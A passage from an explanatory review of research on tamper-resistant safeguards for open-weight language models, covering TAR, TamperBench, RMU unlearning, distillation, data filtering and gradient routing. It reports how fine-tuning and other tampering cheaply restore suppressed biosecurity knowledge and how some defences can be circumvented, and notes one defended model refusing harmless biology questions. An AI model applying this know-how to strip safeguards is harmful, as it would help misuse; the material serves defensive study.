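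Some problems came from how the model was tested. The first released TAR model scored near 25 percent on biosecurity questions in the standard test format. Without any retraining, it scored above 45 percent when researchers asked the same questions in its usual chat format and had graders read its full answers. A later version didn't have this problem but was overly cautious about harmless biology questions.

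### What counts as a fair test

The number of attacks a defense is tested against can also mislead. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 attacks in the earlier version of the TAR paper were the same basic procedure on the same data with different settings. The most successful type accounted for only two of the 28, so it barely affected the average, even though an owner who knows it works has no reason to try the other 26.

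The researchers suggest that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard should withstand, as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not mean that the safe would withstand a much longer attack. A similar rating for a model would need to cover more than fine-tuning, because *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards against fine-tuning can still fail when someone changes the model without training it.

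Within the stated limits, Qi and colleagues want developers to repeat each test with several random seeds, emphasise the worst result, and include attacks designed for the particular defence. They also want tests of harmless uses, which would have caught the trouble with biology questions. They still see value in partial protection, such as a safeguard that only stops owners from removing refusals by accident, provided its developers claim no more than that.

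TAR's developers, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, responded to some of these problems. They reported in the project's code repository, *tamper-resistance* (2024), that one of their training datasets was contaminated. They released a retrained biosecurity model that October and asked people to use it for evaluations. Qi and colleagues used this model for their main results at the developers' request.

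In their final paper, Tamirisa and colleagues thank five of the re-examination's authors for useful discussions. They acknowledge that TAR's protection varies with the type of fine-tuning and depends on which attacks the developer simulates. They suggest that future work could easily fix this by patching particular weaknesses. That is optimistic, because although patching helps against known attacks, it doesn't change copies people have already downloaded.

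TAR made retraining slower. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted the steps a model needed to pass 60 percent on the biosecurity questions at five learning rates, which control how far each step moves the weights. At four of the five, an unprotected model took 10 to 30 steps and one trained with TAR took 66 to 126. At the lowest rate, the unprotected model took 93 steps, while the TAR model was still at 31 percent after 510. An owner who chose a sensible rate would have needed about three to seven times as many steps to retrain the TAR model, but still very few.

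Training steps are a poor unit for comparing papers. One step may process four examples in one experiment and several dozen in another, and a step takes far more computing on a large model than on a small one. Readers can infer little about how much money or time "hundreds of steps" would take unless the researchers also report the batch size and model size.

### Twenty-one models under the same attacks

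Developers of defences have usually chosen their own attacks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. For TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two of the nine simulate an owner accidentally weakening the safeguards.

An automated search ran 40 trials for each of the 189 pairs of model and attack, 7,560 in all, to find effective settings. For each pair, the researchers kept the most harmful result that met their 10 percent rule. Someone attacking a released model could also make many attempts.

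Every model, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences, had at least one StrongREJECT score above 0.74 out of 1. One of those defences, TAR, lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, and none of the other four lowered it as much.

TAR again greatly reduced the model's general ability. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. The researchers attribute 8 points of the difference to the model not giving its answer in the requested format and the rest to wrong answers. StrongREJECT gives lower scores to vague or unconvincing answers, so some of TAR's apparent resistance may come from the model answering everything less well. TamperBench also measures refusals, on which TAR never did well.

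Hossain and colleagues then trained seven defences themselves on each of three models with about 8 billion weights. TAR reduced the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences made the Llama models much less useful, cutting their general scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, but attacks still brought the average harmfulness to at least 0.70.

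The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and very little harmful data. A defence called Booster, once the researchers had tuned it for this attack, reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Even after tuning, neither Booster nor a version of TAR withstood the full attack. So these methods may help against accidents and half-hearted attempts, depending on the model, but there is little evidence that they stop a determined attacker.

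The 21 models had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights. Preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, produced worst scores of 0.88 and 0.93, so size alone did not protect them. These tests covered only one or two kinds of attack, and both models were much smaller than DeepSeek-V3 and other large open-weight models. Fine-tuning a model of that size takes more equipment, which is a separate obstacle.

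### Scoring the whole course of an attack

TamperBench compares a model before and after tampering. Dahlgren and Muhamed argue in *TAMPERTEST* (2026) that this comparison misses how long the safeguard lasted. A model whose safeguard lasts for 400 steps of tampering is harder to tamper with than one whose safeguard fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state.

TamperTest measures a model's safety and capability every 100 steps during 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning. Safety is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. TamperTest multiplies the two at each point, so a model has to keep both to score well. The final score, the tamper resistance integral, is defined as the sum of these products over the attack, but the published values are all below 0.4, so they are evidently averages.

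Four invented models illustrate this. Models A and B both start with a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.60, for a product of 0.45, and both fall to a safety of 0.35. Model C keeps a safety of 0.75 throughout but has a capability of only 0.25. Model D never had a safeguard and has a safety of 0.35 and a capability of 0.80. The last column averages over the run, assuming steady change between measurements.

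| Invented model | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe until step 300 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| B, unsafe by step 100 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| C, safe but barely useful | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| D, never protected | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

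Model A deserves to score higher than B, and C's low score is reasonable if the aim is a useful model. D's score is harder to defend. D has no safeguards to tamper with, yet it ranks above a model that resisted tampering for a while, because D's general ability makes up for its lack of safety. The score therefore combines tamper resistance with how good the model was to begin with.

This affects the published ranking of eleven models. The top two, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini with 0.358 and a small Qwen3 model with 0.334, had no special defence against tampering. The best of three defended Llama 3 models scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1 model. That difference means little because each test used only 100 questions and the two models come from different releases.

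TAR came last, scoring 0.145 in the results table, though the text gives 0.161. During the attack, its safety averaged 0.917 and its capability 0.144. A safety of 0.917 means the model answered only about 8 percent of the biosecurity questions correctly, when guessing would get 25 percent. The model was probably failing to give usable answers at all, so its safety figure is poor evidence that TAR had protected the hazardous knowledge in particular.

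### Simulating stronger attackers

TAR's simulated attacks last 64 steps, while real ones can last as long as the owner likes. Training against longer attacks would help, but it soon takes too much compute because TAR has to run new attacks each time it adjusts the original weights.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) describes a method called PATCHER that reuses each simulated attack. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records how far every weight moved. It then trains the original for 1,000 steps to give safe answers both with its current weights and with the recorded shift added to them. The cycle then repeats with a new simulated attack.

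Fifteen such rounds take 4,500 steps of simulated attack, whereas running a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defensive steps would have taken 4.5 million. A recorded shift can be reused until the original model has changed so much that the shift no longer resembles what a new attack would do. Reusing each shift for 500 steps instead of 200 left protection about the same, but reusing it for 1,000 steps made protection somewhat weaker.

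The main tests of PATCHER used a model with 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuned for 2,000 steps on mostly harmless data. When the harmful examples came from the same collection the developers had used to simulate attacks, the model gave harmful answers to 18 percent of requests on one test set, compared with 56 percent for a model given ordinary refusal training. With harmful examples from a second collection, the figures were 37 and 70 percent, and with a third, 71 and 76 percent. The defence also weakened as the attacker used more examples.

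So PATCHER works best against attacks that resemble the ones its developers simulated, which was also TAR's main limitation. Simulating longer attacks helps but doesn't solve this. Protection improved quickly as the researchers lengthened the simulated attack from 50 steps to 300, but further increases brought smaller gains.

PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary refusal training, slightly less time than TAR, and needed much less memory than TAR. The researchers ran each main test with five seeds and reported the spread, as Qi and colleagues had recommended. But the comparison may be unfair to TAR. The TAR model gave harmful answers to 91 percent of requests on the first test set, far more than the model with only ordinary refusal training. Either TAR is counterproductive on small models or it needed different settings, and TamperBench's results suggest that settings matter a good deal.

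### Making retraining slow

Rosati and colleagues instead try to make the model hard to retrain for any purpose. Fine-tuning reduces the training loss, a measure of the model's error, in steps that follow the local slope. Where the loss curves sharply, a long step can overshoot and increase it, so the steps have to be short. A developer who makes the curvature extreme can force an owner to take steps so small that they achieve nothing.

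The number of steps needed depends on L, a bound on how sharply the penalty curves. Even for the best method of this kind and a simple bowl-shaped valley, the guaranteed number of steps grows with the square root of L. Multiplying L by 10,000 would multiply that number by about 100, and by much more in less favourable cases.

Their method, SpecDef, raises the curvature by enlarging parts of some layers of the model and adding other layers that cancel the effect on its answers. The model's scores on general tests changed by a point or less, a far smaller change than TAR caused. Applying the method to a 20-billion-weight model took less than 15 seconds.

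In experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model that had gone through unlearning, a strong version of SpecDef blocked attempts to retrain the model at every learning rate tested. Retraining damaged the model so badly that its text-prediction loss rose sharply and its biosecurity score stayed near or below chance.

SpecDef as published has a serious disadvantage for honest owners because it slows all retraining. A hospital that wanted to adapt the model to its own records would face the same obstacle as someone seeking weapons knowledge. Rosati and colleagues leave open the possibility of a version that slows retraining only on particular kinds of data.

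Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on their own method. An attacker who understands the defence can restore fast retraining by making the model larger. The size needed grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the developer enlarged parts of the model, so each tenfold increase in that factor adds about the same amount to the size needed. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing retraining, under standard assumptions about how the model is built. The researchers conclude that a better defence will have to work in some other way.

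They therefore recommend this kind of defence for preventing accidents and casual misuse, not for stopping skilled attackers. Even the protection against unskilled owners may not last. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that if a model can help engineer a way around a safeguard, the attacker's skill matters less and the remaining obstacle is mostly cost.

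## Does unlearning remove a capability or hide it?

A model fails a test on unlearned material whether the knowledge was removed or only hidden, but further training can help distinguish the two cases. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn 1,000 unrelated facts, and someone then retrains it on 800 of them. If the other 200 are gone, the retraining can't bring them back, because the facts are unrelated. If the model still has them and has only learned not to produce facts of this kind, the retraining may bring back the 200 as well.

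Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a stricter definition of removal. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949 instead, and that the developer had trained the model and applied unlearning in the same way. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. In symbols:

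I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer to the question, and θ and U(θ) are the weights before and after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, no method could recover the year from the weights. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. A model that has lost the date could still use general knowledge to rule out 1348.

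### How RMU works

The most widely tested method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from the revised version of *The WMDP Benchmark*. In the first version, Li and colleagues pushed the model's internal activity in a direction meant to make it resemble a novice's. They later found that the direction didn't matter and that the method worked by making the activity larger, so RMU uses a random direction.

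A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every fragment of text and passes it to the next layer. RMU fine-tunes the model to change these numbers at one fairly early layer, by making L as small as possible:

L_forget = E[average over t of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²], on hazardous text

L_retain = E[average over t of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²], on harmless text

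L = L_forget + α · L_retain

t is a fragment of text, and E is the average over the texts in each collection. M_updated(t) is the layer's list of numbers in the model being changed, and M_frozen(t) is the list in the original model. The random direction u is a list of numbers scaled to a length of 1 and fixed throughout. The number c sets the size of the target, and α sets the weight given to changes on harmless text.

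Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target is (6, 8). If a fragment from a virology paper gives (1, 2), the squared distance from the target is 5² + 6², or 61, and training reduces it by pushing the activity towards the target. If a harmless fragment used to give (3, 1) and now gives (3.1, 1), the squared difference is 0.01. Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 for Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight model, and at that value the shift adds 1,200 × 0.01, or 12, to the total.

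For biosecurity, Li and colleagues took the hazardous text from research papers on which the WMDP questions were based, and the harmless text from Wikipedia. They did not apply RMU to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) explains why this makes a model fail. After successful unlearning, the chosen layer passes on roughly the same numbers for every hazardous fragment, so the later layers receive little information about the text's content. The model becomes less confident about what comes next and gives wrong or meaningless answers.

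RMU lowered Zephyr's biosecurity score from 63.7 to 31.2 percent, where guessing would score 25. It lowered the score of Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion weights, from 75.3 to 30.7 percent. Both models lost only one or two points on MMLU as a whole, but much more on subjects close to the targeted ones. Zephyr's score fell from 52.4 to 25.9 percent in introductory virology, which is about chance, and from 65 to 45 percent in computer security.

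Li and colleagues also looked for leftover knowledge inside the models. They trained probes to pick the right answer from the internal activity at each layer, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They took this as a sign that RMU does more than superficially hide information.

The probe result is weaker evidence of removal than it seems, because RMU scrambles the activity that a probe uses but may leave the knowledge in the weights. Li and colleagues changed the weights of only three of Zephyr's 32 layers, and they acknowledge that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Deeb and Roger add that people have extracted hazardous information from RMU models even though probes found little in them.

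Li and colleagues then fine-tuned an unlearned 7-billion-weight model on hacking-related text, and its cybersecurity score recovered. They concluded that RMU does not reduce the risk from released weights. They had designed RMU for hosted models, whose provider can reapply unlearning after any fine-tuning and before customers use the model. But the experiment couldn't show whether the knowledge had been hidden, because the model could have relearned it from the fine-tuning text, which covered the same material.

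### A test that rules out re-teaching

Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using questions whose answers reveal almost nothing about one another. One set covered the years of major 20th-century events. Another used MMLU subjects, grouped into broad categories with little in common. For a third, they took WMDP and removed questions that tested skills or relied on the same information as other questions.

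They divided the facts in each set into five parts of 157 questions and applied unlearning to all five. They then retrained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three unlearning methods. The first was RMU. The second, gradient difference, trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly and other text well. The third trains the model on wrong answers.

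The main measure was the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth part after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on the fifth part after the same retraining)

Among models that lost no more than 5 percent of their score on material they were supposed to keep, the recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88 percent for every unlearning method. These models had therefore kept most of the knowledge they were supposed to unlearn.

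The 88 percent recovery rate slightly overstates the recovery because it doesn't allow for guessing. If the original model scored 80 percent, that rate would mean a score of about 70. A model that had lost the capability entirely would still score 25 by guessing, for a recovery rate of 31 percent. Counting only the points above 25, the model that scored 70 would have recovered about 82 percent of the original's score.

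Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. In one experiment, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25 percent. Retraining still brought back much of the model's knowledge of the dates.

Casper and colleagues discuss teaching models false beliefs about hazardous procedures. Deeb and Roger's wrong-answer experiments tested only a simple version of this idea, but the correct answers were still recoverable.

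The researchers invented people with random birth years to check that the retraining wasn't giving away the answers. A model that had never seen these people was trained on four of the five parts of this data. It then scored at most 31.2 percent on the fifth part, not far above guessing.

They also taught a model the invented birth years by fine-tuning and then tried to make it unlearn them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but below 35 percent for the other two methods, about what guessing would produce. Those two methods may have removed the facts, perhaps because fine-tuning had stored them only superficially. Success at unlearning facts added by fine-tuning may therefore not carry over to what a model learned in pretraining.

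Deeb and Roger also checked whether their test could detect knowledge that was certainly still in the model. They taught the birth years to the first half of a model's layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some people's birth years but not others'. Accuracy on the hidden birth years was 35 percent. After they retrained the model on some of these, accuracy on the other hidden ones recovered to 83 percent.

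The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training the model on some facts might not bring back the others. A low recovery rate is therefore good evidence of removal but not proof. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because a skill is hard to divide into pieces that reveal nothing about one another. That is a serious gap for cybersecurity, where much of the concern is about skills rather than facts.

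Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require removal if the knowledge is hard enough to reach.

### Eight methods under the same attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) restored unlearned knowledge with very little work in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to suppress biosecurity knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model for each method. A published TAR model brought the total to 65. They tested each model against 11 attacks, five that changed only the input text and six that changed the model's weights or internal activity.

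The table shows the version of each method that best suppressed biosecurity knowledge while keeping general ability, judged before any attack. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Biosecurity, before attack | After strongest text-only attack | After strongest tampering | MMLU, before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 |
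| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 63 |

Tampering could restore the models from every method except TAR to at least 57 percent. Fine-tuning took no more than 16 steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. TAR resisted tampering much better, but it had damaged the model's fluency so badly that Che and colleagues call its resistance "unremarkable".

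Unlike Deeb and Roger, Che and colleagues did not separate the facts used for retraining from those used for testing, so the models may have relearned some answers. But a 30-point gain on WMDP's 1,273 biosecurity questions would mean about 380 more correct answers. A model is unlikely to learn that much in 16 steps, so most of the knowledge must already have been there.

A good result before an attack did little to predict the result afterwards. Che and colleagues gave each model an unlearning score. A score of 1 meant that the model could only guess on biosecurity and had lost nothing else. Representation rerouting, which redirects a model's internal activity on unwanted text, scored highest, at 0.96, but tampering still brought the model's biosecurity score back to 66 percent.

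Unlearning worked much better against attackers who could change only the prompt. No text-only attack raised the score of any unlearned model in the table to more than 39 percent. Unlearning is therefore more useful for a hosted model than for released weights.

### Training a fresh model on the old one's answers

The difficulty of removing a capability may come from keeping the original weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another only on English. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

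The researchers then trained both models on Korean. The bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it, so it must have kept something useful in its weights. They found the same pattern in arithmetic when multiplication and division were the unwanted skills. An exam would therefore not have revealed the hidden ability, even if unlearning had made the model behave almost exactly like one that never had it.

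Lee and colleagues also trained a third model to imitate the English-only one, this time starting from random weights. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation, and here it passed on the behaviour without the hidden ability.

In practice, a developer doesn't have a perfectly ignorant model to distill. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to a model, using three methods including RMU, and distilled each result into a fresh model. The fresh models took considerably longer to relearn the unwanted ability than the unlearned models they were distilled from, and in some cases nearly as long as a model whose training data had never included it.

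The results also depended on which unlearning method was used first. In arithmetic, a model unlearned with RMU had only 62 percent accuracy on the skills it was supposed to keep and 6.8 percent on the unwanted ones. A method that trains the model to spread its guesses evenly on unwanted material left accuracy at 80 percent on the skills to keep and 1.3 percent on the unwanted ones. Distillation after RMU still improved on RMU alone, but the resulting model was less resistant than one distilled after the other method.

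The main disadvantage is cost, because the developer has to train a new model from scratch. Lee and colleagues propose a cheaper version, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO). It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation. If m is the amount of damage, each weight becomes:

new weight = (1 − m) × old weight + m × b × random noise

b sets the strength of the noise. With m at 0.6, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20 before the noise is added. More damage makes the hidden ability harder to recover but also lengthens the repair.

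At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 percent of the compute. It also required labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering before training would require checking all of it.

These figures come from the small language and arithmetic experiments. If the same proportions held for gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, UNDO would take roughly 1.3 to 1.7 million more. Ordinary unlearning takes far less compute. Li and colleagues used at most 500 training steps for RMU. But developers often distil large models into smaller ones anyway to make them cheaper to run, and applying unlearning first would add little compute.

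The evidence that UNDO works on hazardous knowledge is much weaker. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights, with m set to only 0.25. It slowed relearning of WMDP's biosecurity and cybersecurity material in every configuration, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by an average of 4.88 percent. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the model too little, because the distillation used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training. That is plausible, but testing it would require a much longer training run.

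### Work from 2026

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that unlearned models still quickly regain what they unlearned when retrained, and proposes an explanation. A model's internal activity varies along many directions, but a few account for most of the variation. Ordinary unlearning mainly separates unwanted material from the rest along these dominant directions, and retraining easily reverses the change. The proposed method also changes minor directions, where most of the change survives retraining.

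*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) likewise reports that recent studies consistently find that unlearned models leak forgotten information. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods suppress a model's outputs while its internal activity still carries the knowledge, and aims to remove the knowledge from that activity completely. The results for RMU are a reason for caution, because Li and colleagues' probes found almost nothing in the activity, yet Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge by retraining.

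In March 2026, Casper and colleagues raised the possibility that training a finished model can never deeply remove some kinds of knowledge. They suggested running tamper-resistance methods for longer or during pretraining. Lee and colleagues' results support the idea that the starting weights matter, although distillation addresses the problem by replacing those weights.

These papers don't change the overall conclusion, but they leave open how well it applies to much larger models. *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) still uses the 7-billion-weight Zephyr for its WMDP test. Li and colleagues applied RMU to Yi-34B but tested recovery by fine-tuning on only a 7-billion-weight model, and Che and colleagues used only models with 8 billion weights. RMU is unlikely to be more permanent in a larger model, because it changes only three layers there too.

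## Is a capability that was never learned harder to restore?

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the unwanted knowledge, while data filtering is meant to keep the model from acquiring it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes a strong claim for filtering: "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user".

An owner can't reactivate a capability the model never learned, but can still teach it to the model. Experiments have produced very different results on how much more work it takes to teach a capability than to reactivate one.

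### Training without the dangerous text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main test on language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about the biology that WMDP covers. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

Their filter has two stages. A program first searches every document for terms such as "pathogen", using a list that a language model compiled from scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the main training data, stay in. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then checks whether the other documents concern the unwanted subject. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model.

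The filtering relied mostly on the list of terms. For the strongly filtered model, the researchers discarded every document the list flagged, which was 8.42 percent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. The weakly filtered model differed only in the final stage, where the researchers kept the flagged documents that the classifier cleared and discarded 4.96 percent of documents. Many of the discarded documents were probably about harmless biology.

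Some of WMDP's multiple-choice questions can be answered without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology section, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance in that format. They did somewhat better on multiple choice, though still worse than the unfiltered model. They showed no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

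The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it scored about 50 percent on the standard biology questions, compared with 70 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The filter therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a stronger model.

Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did, but it was much easier to undo. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood.

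Fine-tuning on unrelated text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' biology scores. The unchanged scores are good evidence that the knowledge was missing and not just hidden.

The safeguard is cheap to reverse. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat the 305 million tokens as roughly what it takes to restore the lost performance. They estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50, and that reversing the safeguard costs less than $100, if the owner already has suitable text.

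O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good data will be the bigger obstacle, and cite the $200,000 cost of WMDP. But that figure includes the test questions, so it is a poor guide to the cost of collecting text for fine-tuning.

### When the owner supplies the information

A filtered model may be able to use a fact it never learned if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, each of which a non-expert could answer easily with a particular paper's abstract but not without it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

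Models with circuit breaking did badly even when given the answer, because the method interferes with how a model processes the whole subject, so it works well alongside filtering. Filtered models with circuit breaking were also more resistant than models with either defence alone when the prompt included worked examples or when someone altered the model's internal activity. But none of the defences, alone or combined, worked against an owner who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

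O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right document can read it without a model's help. This is reassuring if the danger lies in a single fact, but less so if the model mainly helps by explaining difficult papers or combining information from many of them, which a filtered model might still do.

The researchers also tried adding false information about biothreats to the training data, hoping it would make the truth harder to learn. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suggest that even wrong text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

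### Deleting the weights that hold the knowledge

Filters make mistakes, and a model can learn from whatever they miss. A developer can instead keep the unwanted text in the training data, confine what the model learns from it to certain weights, and delete those weights before release. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced this idea in *Gradient Routing* (2024).

The gradient is the list of changes that a piece of training text would make to the weights. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on what the text is about. If a passage on virology would normally change a reserved weight by 0.02 and an ordinary weight by 0.03, the developer can let only the reserved weight change.

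Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking through Anthropic's fellowship programme. It handles training text in three ways:

- Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights.
- Some text labelled as harmless passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
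- The remaining text, which may include unwanted material that nobody has labelled, trains the whole model normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The main advantage is that unwanted text mostly changes the reserved weights even when it is unlabelled. Once those weights are good at a subject, the model uses them for it, so further text on the subject mainly adjusts them. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then deleted the weights reserved for Spanish. They had left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as if it had been trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount.

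Shilov and colleagues then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Restoring its knowledge of biology to the level of an unfiltered model took 350 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 50 for a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. A model trained without Wikipedia's biology articles took 325 steps, and one trained without its medicine, chemistry and earth science articles as well took 350.

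Gradient masking was therefore no harder to reverse than strict filtering, but it kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects. It needed about 6 percent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects by adding a removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could then make versions of one model with different abilities. In a model with 800 million weights, deleting modules worked about as well as filtering, including after limited retraining.

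When the researchers labelled only half the training text, deletion worked better than filtering. The model with deleted modules predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, while the filtered model matched one 85 percent of the way through. The 60 percent result is better than it may sound, because much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is general knowledge of language and science.

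### How much harder is relearning?

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, by token count, and trained models with up to 1.03 billion weights. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

The table compares their largest model with the Wikipedia model from Shilov and colleagues.

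| Experiment | Method | Text needed to restore the subject (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | Unlearning with RMU | 13 |
| | Filtering out biology | 85 |
| | Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 |
| | Selective gradient masking | 92 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine | Filtering out documents | 0.10 |
| | Filtering out documents, then RMU | 0.15 |
| | Filtering out individual tokens | 0.23 |
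| | Filtering plus suppression during training | 2.09 |

In the medical experiment, retraining on 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, was enough to undo document filtering. Some of this recovery may come from learning how medical papers are written rather than from medical knowledge, since both the retraining text and the test consisted of such papers. The two experiments also differed in training data and in how the researchers retrained the models, so the totals in the two halves of the table are not closely comparable.

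Glarou and Jaggi's best method combined filtering with suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. Relearning then took 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone, and the model lost little general ability. Applying RMU to the finished filtered model raised the amount of text needed to only about 1.5 times that of filtering alone.

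A capability that was never learned isn't always harder to restore than one that was suppressed. Suppression added to a finished model is usually weak, but suppression throughout training can protect a model better than filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi don't yet know why. Their strongest protection still failed after further training on an amount of text equal to 0.01 percent of what the model had originally trained on.

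Filtering methods also vary in how much unwanted material they leave in the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because an article on another subject may contain a few sentences about medicine. They note that GPT-2 learned some French from scattered phrases in English web pages.

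In their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, document filtering left medical ability at the level an unfiltered model would reach with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The better of their two token filters left it at the level an unfiltered model would reach with about one seven-thousandth. Restoring medical ability took only 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after RMU, but 13 times as much after token filtering. An owner or regulator who is told only that a developer filtered the training data therefore has little idea how well the limit will hold.

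### Biological models and public data

Developers of some gene and protein models have already filtered training data to make the models safer to release. Evo 2 was trained on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs, but its developers left out viruses that can infect human cells, which weakened its predictions about human viruses, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. *Protein Set Transformer* notes that the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, also removed viral sequences.

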